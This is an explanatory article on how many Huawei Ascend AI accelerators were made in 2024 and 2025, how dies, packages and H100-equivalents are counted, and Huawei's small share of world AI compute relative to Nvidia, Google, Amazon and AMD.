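# How many Ascend chips Huawei makes, and China's share of the world's AI compute

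## What is being counted: dies, packaged chips and computing power

Ascend is the Chinese company Huawei's line of AI accelerators, which are processors built to train and run AI models. Huawei does not publish how many it makes, and outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about a million. The US Department of Commerce forecast 200,000 in June 2025, according to *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates the year's output at 800,000.

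Since October 2022 the United States has barred its companies from selling their best accelerators to China, and the case for keeping or loosening the ban depends partly on how much of the gap Huawei can fill. Some of the variation in estimates of Huawei's output comes from uncertainty about what goes on inside the factories, but a good deal of it comes from writers using the word "chips" for different objects.

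### From wafer to server

Huawei designs the Ascend, and a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) prints the circuits onto a wafer. A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, usually 300 millimetres across, that is cut into rectangular pieces called dies. The die that does the arithmetic is called the compute die.

At least some Ascend chips appear to contain dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that the US government, the laboratory TechInsights and others acquired Ascends and found TSMC dies in every one. US sanctions forbid TSMC to supply Huawei, but Huawei got round them by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo, which left it with a stock of dies to draw on. SMIC, China's leading foundry, can also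 make Ascend dies, on a 7-nanometre-class process. Press accounts have often attributed the whole line to SMIC, as the market research firm TrendForce (2025) did with the 910C, Huawei's main accelerator of 2025.

A 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres, by Epoch AI's figures, so roughly 80 whole dies fit on a wafer. Many of them don't work. The share that works, called the yield, falls steeply as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to have a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70 percent on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would yield 12 percent on an 800-square-millimetre die.

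The compute die needs memory close by. Accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea have made most of the HBM Huawei uses. Two Chinese firms, CXMT and XMC, are only now starting to produce it in volume, and the shortage of HBM has become the main limit on Ascend output.

A packaging plant then sets the compute dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a base with very dense wiring, and seals everything into one package. China's large packaging firms include JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Some packages fail at this stage too, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent survive. A buyer would call the finished package a chip, and "unit" in the rest of this text means a package.

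Packages then go onto cards or server boards. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Huawei engineers, describes a server with eight 910Cs and four ordinary processors. Forty-eight of these servers make a CloudMatrix384, a machine of 384 Ascends that fills 16 racks.

### The chips and their specifications

The table gives peak speeds in teraflops, or trillions of arithmetic operations per second. Peak speed depends on precision, the number of bits in each number the chip handles. The FP16, FP8 and FP4 formats use 16, 8 and 4 bits, and a chip built for the shorter formats performs more operations per second with them. Bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the compute die.

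| Chip | Compute dies | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Bandwidth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 | about 390 | none | none | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s | 2023 |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | about 780 | none | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | early 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | not given | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | not given | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | late 2026 |
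| Ascend 960 | not given | not given | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | late 2027 (plan) |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 2024 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 | 148 | 296 | none | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2 | about 2,250 | about 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 2025 |

The speeds and dates for the 950s and the 960 are Huawei's own figures, from Xu (2025), *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech given that September. Their memory figures come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and the 910C's from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Most of the Nvidia entries are Nvidia's published specifications. The table leaves out the doubled speeds that Nvidia also advertises for "sparse" data, in which half the numbers are zero.

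Huawei gives no simple peak speed for a single 910C, so the figure of 780 teraflops is derived from other numbers. Xu gives 300 petaflops (300,000 teraflops) for a full machine of 384 chips, or 781 per chip. The efficiency figures in Zuo and colleagues' paper imply about 750. TrendForce gave 320, which fits one of the 910C's two dies much better than the whole chip, so using it would understate the 910C's computing power by more than half. The 910B row is half the 910C figure because XPU.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void* describes the 910C as essentially two 910Bs in one package.

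Huawei sells the 950 with the same compute silicon and either cheap, slow memory or fast memory that is scarce. The 950's dies are smaller than the 910C's, probably because small dies are easier for SMIC to make.

### One million dies

A million working compute dies can be packaged as a million 910Bs or, at two dies each, as 500,000 910Cs. The total computing power is about the same either way, even though the number of packaged chips is twice as high for the 910B.

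Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs across 2024 and 2025. That is 1.85 million chips in total. But a 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the same dies could have made anywhere from 1.45 million chips, if all were 910Cs, to 2.9 million, if all were 910Bs. These totals assume that every chip survives packaging. With Epoch AI's 80 percent survival rate, the 1.85 million falls to about 1.5 million.

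The number of chips that a stockpile of memory can supply also depends on the type of chip. A 910C uses eight stacks of memory, so the 13 million stacks that Patel and colleagues believe Huawei stockpiled would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. A 910B has half as much memory, so if its stacks are the same size, the stockpile would be enough for more than three million 910Bs.

Nvidia has also counted both ways. It announced a rack in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages. In his speech, given between the announcement and the renaming, Xu said a coming Huawei machine with 8,192 accelerators would have 56.8 times as many as Nvidia's rack. That ratio is only correct if Huawei's packages are divided by Nvidia's 144 dies. Counting packages for both gives a ratio of about 114, so the mismatch understated Huawei's advantage in the number of accelerators.

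### Capacity, production, shipments and stock

Capacity is what a factory could turn out, and analysts usually measure it in wafer starts per month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have nearly 50,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2025. At 80 dies per wafer, that is enough for nearly 48 million 910C dies a year, far more than any estimate of Ascend output. But the same factories also make phone processors and other products, many dies fail, and each pair of good dies needs eight stacks of memory. Converting capacity into a chip count requires guesses about all three factors.

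Production is the number of finished packages that work. Shipments are the packages that leave the maker for customers, and they lag behind production when chips wait in a warehouse. A shipment count may also leave out chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud business. Installed stock is all the chips in use on a given date, including those from earlier years.

So four different chip counts can be correct for the same year. In a hypothetical year, SMIC might have the capacity to make dies for a million packages, but enough memory arrives for only 800,000, and 700,000 of those reach customers by the end of December. Customers were already running 500,000 older Ascends, so the total in use rises to 1.2 million. A news report could correctly give either 700,000 or 1.2 million as the number of Huawei chips.

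Estimates based on factory data and those based on sales can differ for the same year simply because they count chips at different stages of production. Epoch AI, for example, allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished Ascend that uses it, so wafers started after July count towards the next year's chips.

Two reports disagree about what SemiAnalysis's best-known figure for 2025, 805,000 units, measures. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* gives it as the firm's projection of the year's shipments, up from 507,000 in 2024. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* treats it as foundry capacity that Huawei could not fully use because it lacked memory. On that reading, actual output was lower by an unknown amount. The figure comes from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025),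 *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, most of which is behind a paywall, and this probably added to the confusion. Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 units produced is more consistent with The Decoder's version.

Huawei's only firm figure for installed stock came in September 2025, when Xu said the company had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip machines since March. If each was full, they held about 115,000 910Cs. That is a minimum for the stock at that date, because it leaves out all 910Bs and any 910Cs in smaller servers.

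### H100-equivalents

Even a perfect count of packages would not measure how much computing power China has gained, because the packages differ so much. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia accelerator released in 2022. They divide a chip's peak speed by the H100's peak speed at the same precision, then multiply by the number of chips.

Epoch AI compares chips at FP8 where they support it, dividing their speed by the H100's 1,979 teraflops. A 950 at 1,000 teraflops is then worth 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no FP8 hardware, so Epoch AI compares it at FP16, where the H100 reaches 989 teraflops. At about 800 teraflops, a 910C is worth 0.8 of an H100. Half a million 910Cs therefore come to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, while half a million of the newer 950s come to only 250,000. The number of chips can rise while total compute stays flat or falls,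 which could happen in 2026 as Huawei's production shifts from the 910C to the 950.

Converting to H100-equivalents removes the ambiguity between counting dies and counting packaged chips. A 910B has one die and counts as about 0.4 of an H100, while a 910C has two and counts as about 0.8, so a million dies come to about 400,000 H100-equivalents in either package.

US export rules use a similar measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. McGuire uses this measure too. By it, the 910C has 80 percent of the performance of an H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100.

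These comparisons depend on measuring chips by arithmetic speed at one precision. The next table shows how many H100s one chip equals under three choices of measure. The middle column divides each chip's fastest low-precision speed by the H100's FP8 speed, because the H100 cannot do FP4 arithmetic. The 910C supports neither FP8 nor FP4, so the column uses its FP16 ratio.

| Chip | By FP8 (910C: FP16) | By FP4 where the chip has it | By memory bandwidth |
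|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| Ascend 960 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 2.87 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.27 | 6.82 | 2.39 |

Counting operations at FP4 instead of FP8 doubles the computing power of a 950 and triples that of a B300. Huawei therefore gains on the old H100 but falls further behind Nvidia's current chips: the B300 is 4.5 times as fast as a 950 at FP8 and 6.75 times as fast at FP4. Comparisons across formats call for caution because a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one, and not every job tolerates the loss of precision. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that a popular measure of Nvidia's progress, which moves from FP16 down to FP4 over the years, gives nearly double their own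 estimate.

Bandwidth changes the ranking more drastically. The H20, which Nvidia weakened so that it would be allowed to sell it in China, can do about a seventh as much arithmetic as an H100 but has more bandwidth. When a language model answers a question, it first reads the prompt (prefill), doing a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time (decode). During decode, the chip must fetch the model's parameters repeatedly while doing little arithmetic on each, so bandwidth usually limits its speed. A data centre that mainly runs decode would therefore do better with H20s than an H100-equivalent count suggests. By contrast, Huawei's 950PR can do as much arithmetic as a 950DT but has only 40 percent of its bandwidth, and Huawei sells it mainly for prefill.

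Arithmetic speed is still the usual measure of computing power, mostly because training large models takes so much arithmetic and every maker publishes its chips' speeds. It is a reasonable choice, though a count of H100-equivalents reflects only the chips' specifications.

### What a chip delivers

Peak speed is the rate at which a chip's arithmetic units could work if data always arrived on time. In practice they are idle part of the time, waiting for data from memory or other chips, and how long they wait depends largely on the software. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so most analysts assume that Ascends reach a smaller share of their peak speed than Nvidia's chips do.

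DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, reportedly found that a 910C performs at 60 percent of an H100, well below the 80 percent that official specifications suggest. McGuire uses this as evidence that those specifications overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. One passage compares the 910C with the H100 and another compares it with the H200. The difference matters because the H200 has over 40 percent more memory bandwidth than the H100.

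The original source of the claim that the 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*, the account most people cite, limits the figure to inference (running a finished model rather than training one) and names no paper, test model or conditions. Themis Qi, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, traced it to an article on a WeChat account called AGIHunt, which said "up to 60 percent" in "reasoning tasks". As people repeated the figure, they dropped "up to" and treated a maximum as an average. "Reasoning" is probably a mistranslation of "inference", as Chinese uses one word for both. XPU.pub attributes the number to "since-deleted" DeepSeek reports and adds that details are unavailable.

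The 60 percent figure may reflect the chips' peak speeds rather than a discount from them. XPU.pub remarked that it was in line with the ratio of the 910C's peak speed to the H100's. That holds if each 910C die runs at TrendForce's figure of 320 teraflops, since two dies make 640, or 65 percent of an H100. It doesn't hold with Huawei's later, higher figure. Either way, the 60 percent would replace the 0.8 H100-equivalent figure, and multiplying the two would count the same shortfall twice.

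Better documented tests exist, though they come from an interested party. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek's R1 model on 256 910Cs and compared the results with published ones for Nvidia hardware. Each 910C processed 5,655 tokens per second in prefill, against 6,288 for an H100, and 1,943 in decode, against 2,172. Both ratios are about 0.9, higher than the chips' peak speeds would predict. The ratios drop to 0.72 and 0.84 against DeepSeek's own best published runs on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. Huawei's engineers had tuned their system for this model, and ordinary customers will not get as much out of it. Still, the tests report their settings, and they suggest that a flat 60 percent is too low for well-tuned inference on a 910C.

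A more recent remark points the other way. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, a leaked transcript has DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, telling investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. If the Nvidia chips are as fast as the B300 in the table, each Huawei chip equals roughly 0.57 of an H100. That is slightly above the 950's value on paper and well below the 910C's, but Liang does not seem to have specified which Ascends they were.

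Training demands more of the chips than inference because thousands of them have to work together for weeks without failing. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia chips.

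## The rest of the world's output: Nvidia, AMD and custom chips

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI accelerators in 2025 and Huawei made about 800,000. Other firms also supply a good deal of the world's computing power. AMD, another American chip designer, sells a competing line called Instinct. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and the Trainium, mainly for their own data centres. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon don't publish regular unit counts, so outsiders estimate them from revenue, prices and occasional remarks by executives.

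### Nvidia, 2024 to 2026

Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing, excluding networking equipment, every quarter. It was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts estimate the number of chips sold. They split each quarter's revenue between chip models, using comments from Nvidia's earnings calls, and divide by an estimated price, which for a B300 is between $38,000 and $49,000. Epoch AI's quarterly table lists 541,000 B300s for July to September 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 461,000 to 638,000. At $43,000 each, 541,000 chips come to about $23 billion of sales.

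Almost all of Nvidia's sales in these two years came from two generations of chip. Hopper includes the H100, the H200 and the weakened H20 for China, and Blackwell includes the B200 and B300. Adding up the quarterly table by model gives these totals, in millions:

| Nvidia chip | Units, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | Units, 2025 to 26 October | H100-equivalents, 2025 to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
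| H100 and H200 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| H20 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| B200 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.40 | 3.54 |
| B300 | none | none | 0.94 | 2.37 |
| Total | 3.84 | 3.32 | 3.58 | 6.69 |

Each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s in this table, slightly more than the 2.27 that follows from the B300's standard specifications, because the chips in Nvidia's rack systems run about 10 percent faster. Counting units understates Blackwell's share of computing power but overstates that of the H20, which made up a quarter of the chips Nvidia sold in 2024 but only 4 percent of the computing power.

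The 2025 columns stop in October because Nvidia's fiscal quarter ended then. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart that uses the same measure, gives Nvidia 2.96 million H100-equivalents for the whole fourth quarter. Adding the 5.97 million for the first nine months brings the year's total to about 8.9 million. Between 2024 and 2025, Nvidia's unit sales grew by only 17 percent, while the computing power it sold grew 2.7 times.

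Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s in computing power. The average chip would equal 3.9 H100s, about twice the 2025 average, because Nvidia has begun selling a faster generation called Rubin.

Nvidia's revenue provides a rough check on the total of 5.9 million chips a year. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than double the year before. Computing hardware has usually made up 80 to 85 percent of that revenue, which would be $86 billion to $91 billion. That would mean Nvidia sold about two million chips that quarter at $43,000 each, or about 1.6 million at $55,000. The yearly total averages just under 1.5 million a quarter, which is plausible for a year in which sales kept rising, but may be a little low.

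The 23 million figure is less certain. If all 5.9 million chips were Blackwells, they would come to about 15 million H100-equivalents, so the other eight million depends on how many Rubins Nvidia ships before the year ends. Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter on sale, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, and it came late in the year. But Nvidia expects its total revenue to rise from $115.8 billion that quarter to about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

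Forecasts for 2026 that relied on Nvidia's 2025 plans are probably too low. In late 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company was on track for $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue by the end of 2026 and had already delivered $150 billion of it, according to National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*. That left $350 billion for about 14 months. If Nvidia meets its latest forecast, its revenue from all products will total $342 billion in the three quarters from late April 2026 to January 2027.

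### Six million GPUs or three million

Nvidia has given one direct count of its recent sales, and it is easy to misread. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped four million Hopper GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's name for its accelerators) and six million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites the small print on Huang's slide, which says that Blackwell and Rubin have two GPUs per chip. Huang was counting dies, as Nvidia did when it named the NVL144 rack. The six million Blackwell GPUs are therefore three million packages, and the total for both generations is seven million packages, not ten million.

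Mixing up packages and dies distorts comparisons between Nvidia's output and Huawei's. The 4.5 million packages Nvidia sold in 2025 contained roughly 7.7 million compute dies, since a Hopper has one and a Blackwell has two. Epoch AI's 800,000 Ascends contained about 1.4 million, since it believes 600,000 of them were two-die 910Cs. Huawei's output is 18 percent of Nvidia's whether both are counted in packages or in dies, but dividing Huawei's packages by Nvidia's dies gives only 10 percent.

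Huang's count is also the best available check on the revenue method. For the same period, Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, compared with Huang's four million and three million. The totals are within 3 percent, so the model may assign too much revenue to Hopper. You and colleagues suggest this, and also that their Blackwell prices could be too high. They leave the difference unresolved because the overall result is close. The gap is larger in computing power, because a Blackwell has much more of it than a Hopper. Using Huang's numbers would add nearly 0.9 million H100-equivalents to Nvidia's total, more than Huawei's entire output in 2025.

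### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct accelerators together with that from ordinary server processors, but it has said that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from this that AMD sold about 480,000 Instinct chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents. Most were MI300Xs, which are rated at about 1.3 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and sold for $10,000 to $15,000.

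AMD then had a poor first half of 2025 because US export controls blocked the chip it had designed for China and demand for its new MI325X was weak. Epoch AI's estimates for the first nine months total 313,000 chips and $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion in revenue. Voronoi puts AMD's fourth quarter at 226,000 H100-equivalents, which brings the total for the year to about 690,000. If the mix of chips stayed the same as in the third quarter, AMD sold around 440,000 units in 2025. Huawei made nearly twice as many accelerators as AMD that year, but their combined computing power was only about three quarters of AMD's.

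Google's TPUs are a much larger business, and the evidence for them comes from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, orders them from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives said that custom accelerators made up 65 to 70 percent of that revenue, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google, and similar reasoning gives about $12 billion for 2025.

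The price of a TPU is also an estimate. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging, then adds a profit margin of around 60 percent for Broadcom. By this method, Google would pay about $4,100 for a TPU v6e that costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make, and about $12,000 for the more powerful v7. Two outside reports put the v7 at $12,000 and $13,000, though another said $8,000.

Dividing spending by price gives 2.2 million TPUs in 2024. These equalled 0.73 million H100-equivalents, because most were the small v5e, which has a fifth of an H100's speed. In 2025 Google moved to the v6e, which is nearly as fast as an H100. Its total rose to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including Voronoi's figure of 976,000 for the fourth quarter. The number of chips was between 2.5 million and 3.1 million, depending on how many v7s arrived that quarter.

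These results depend heavily on when Google switches models. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the group revised its date for Google's move to newer chips to an earlier one, which raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36 percent but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined computing power of all TPUs up to the end of 2025 at almost four million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

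Amazon's Trainium shows how wrong an estimate can be when there is no revenue figure to start from. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, by You and colleagues, started from two large data centres that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic. They believed these held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, guessed that this was roughly half of all Trainium2 chips, and arrived at 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon said that just over 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million the next month.

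The revised figures are about 300,000 of those chips in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025. Each is equivalent to about two thirds of an H100, so the 2025 chips come to 0.74 million H100-equivalents, down from 1.35 million in the old estimate. Epoch AI leaves out the Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. Morgan Stanley forecast 180,000 Trainium3 chips for the year, but it did so in February.

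### The world total

| Company | Units, 2024 (millions) | H100-equivalents, 2024 (millions) | Units, 2025 (millions) | H100-equivalents, 2025 (millions) | Share of 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 65% |
| Google | 2.2 | 0.73 | 2.5 to 3.1 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Amazon | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.24 to 0.39 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 5% |
| AMD | 0.48 | 0.55 | about 0.44 | 0.69 | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 4% |
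| Total | 7.4 to 8.2 | about 5.1 | 9.3 to 9.9 | about 13.7 | 100% |

Huawei's 2025 output was 5.9 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, but only 3.8 percent of the five companies' total. The difference is larger in units, where Huawei's output was 18 percent of Nvidia's but about 8 percent of the total. Most of the difference comes from Google, which shipped more than five times as much computing power as Huawei in 2025.

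The total of 13.7 million combines Epoch AI's quarterly table, its later correction for Amazon, and Voronoi's fourth-quarter figures. Epoch AI says only that the companies it tracks sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and about 20 million since 2022. The second figure is consistent with the 13.7 million, since adding about 5.1 million for 2024 and 1.6 million for 2022 and 2023 gives 20.4 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a lower cumulative total of more than 15 million, but it dates from January 2026, before the group raised its TPU estimates.

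The table leaves out some chips, including Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and from Huawei's Chinese rivals. Epoch AI thinks chips from makers it doesn't track probably account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Adding that much to the 2025 total would lower Huawei's share to about 3.5 percent.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its 90 percent intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. It describes its Nvidia figures as the most certain and its Trainium figures as the least. It puts Huawei's 2025 output at 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. If everyone else's output could be a fifth higher or lower, about the same uncertainty as in the B300 figure for a single quarter, Huawei's share was between 3 and 5.5 percent. Nearly all of these numbers come from one research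 group, so a mistake in its approach could affect several rows at once. Only Huang's count and Amazon's statement check them directly, and Amazon's statement led to a large correction.

A total for 2026 requires a guess about Google, Amazon and AMD. If Nvidia keeps its 65 percent share, its 23 million H100-equivalents imply a world total of about 35 million. Epoch AI also finds that quarterly sales of computing power have grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a range of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, the 2025 total of 13.7 million would grow to about 45 million. The 35 million estimate seems safer, since growth from 2024 to 2025 was about 2.7 times. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth 0.88 million H100-equivalents, which would be about 2.5 percent of 35 million or 2 percent of 45 million. Huawei's share of the world's new computing power would therefore shrink even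 though it would make nearly twice as many chips as in 2025.

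## Output in 2025: the Commerce Department's 200,000 and SemiAnalysis's 805,000

During 2025, the US Commerce Department expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 Ascends that year, while SemiAnalysis expected 805,000. After the year ended, Epoch AI estimated the total at 800,000.

### Kessler's testimony

The Commerce Department's figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who ran US export controls, who testified to a House subcommittee on 12 June 2025 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget*, 2025). According to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025), he said that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" and that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. He also warned members against "a false sense of security", because China was investing huge amounts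 and catching up quickly.

Some reports credit the number to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who had used it a week earlier. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), Lutnick estimated that China could make about 200,000 advanced chips, counting those for smartphones as well as AI. That estimate can't be right, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year and SMIC makes processors for them. At the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, asked whether 200,000 was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's. Kessler limited the figure to the Ascend line, according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

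Kessler did not explain how the department had reached the number. When Representative Ami Bera called it "a surprisingly small number" and asked how China was closing the gap, Kessler described US policy. So nobody outside the government knows whether the estimate started from factory data, intelligence or sales. Kessler also didn't specify the mix of chips, which matters because a 910C has twice the computing power of a 910B. Most importantly, he did not say whether the figure included chips that Huawei assembled from its stock of TSMC dies.

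Kessler said "at or below" 200,000, so the figure is also an upper limit. Some retellings present it as a plain forecast. For example, Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) says Huawei can make "just 200,000".

### SemiAnalysis's 805,000

Three months after the hearing, Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". In their model, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, made up of 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs. They describe these as units shipped, so The Decoder read the figure correctly and Design & Reuse did not. The confusion is understandable, because they open the same report by saying they expect Huawei to be able to make "millions of chips" in 2025. That figure makes sense only as a count of dies or of the chips the factories could make with unlimited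 memory.

The model has two main inputs, compute dies and memory, and whichever runs out first limits the number of finished chips. Patel and colleagues put the foreign supply at 2.9 million dies from TSMC and 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The table below compares this supply with what the shipments would have used. The comparison uses Epoch AI's assumptions that a fifth of packages fail, wasting their dies and memory, and that a fifth of the memory went to Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei. A 910C needs two dies and eight stacks, and a 910B needs one die and four stacks.

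| | Compute dies (millions) | Memory stacks (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| In the 805,000 chips of 2025 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| The same, with packaging losses | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| The 507,000 chips of 2024, if all 910Bs, with losses | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Memory for other Chinese chipmakers | none | 2.6 |
| Total used, with losses | 2.5 | 12.4 |
| Foreign supply | 2.9 | 13.0 |

The numbers fit together well, with memory nearly used up by the end of 2025, as Patel and colleagues predicted. More surprisingly, the TSMC dies alone are enough for every Ascend in their count for both years, with about 400,000 left over. The surplus would be smaller if some of the 2024 chips were 910Cs, but SMIC would still have had to contribute few dies, if any. Patel and colleagues say that their totals include dies from both foundries and would be much lower without the TSMC stock.

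### The dies from TSMC

The best evidence that Huawei used TSMC dies comes from teardowns of the chips. TechInsights (2025), a Canadian teardown laboratory, analysed the 910B in 2024 and announced on 25 August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), the laboratory found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in multiple 910Cs. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation, according to GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC'*. Epoch AI believes HBM2E made up most of Huawei's stockpile.

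The laboratory's work on the 910B had already shown how Huawei got the dies. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered a chip from TSMC that closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei before US sanctions. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo once the resemblance came out, though Sophgo denied any link to Huawei. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, Verdict reported. That month, the Commerce Department also limited advanced chip production to approved designers, to stop Huawei from using another front company.

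In a 2024 report on China's chip factories, SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of wafers through Sophgo and other firms, few compared with the tens of thousands that SMIC had run for the Ascend. By April 2025, Patel and colleagues had concluded that TSMC made the vast majority of Ascend dies. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would take at least 36,000 wafers.

Other estimates of the number of dies are fairly close. US officials put it at more than two million, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said TSMC had made nearly three million chips to Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*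 (2025). The possible fine of $1 billion or more is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate that the wafers cost $500 million, because the rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the sales.

Estimates of SMIC's output depend on how many dies TSMC supplied. If TSMC supplied 2.9 million, Huawei could have shipped 805,000 chips without any Chinese-made dies. If it supplied only two million, Huawei would have been nearly half a million dies short over the two years, and SMIC must have made up the difference.

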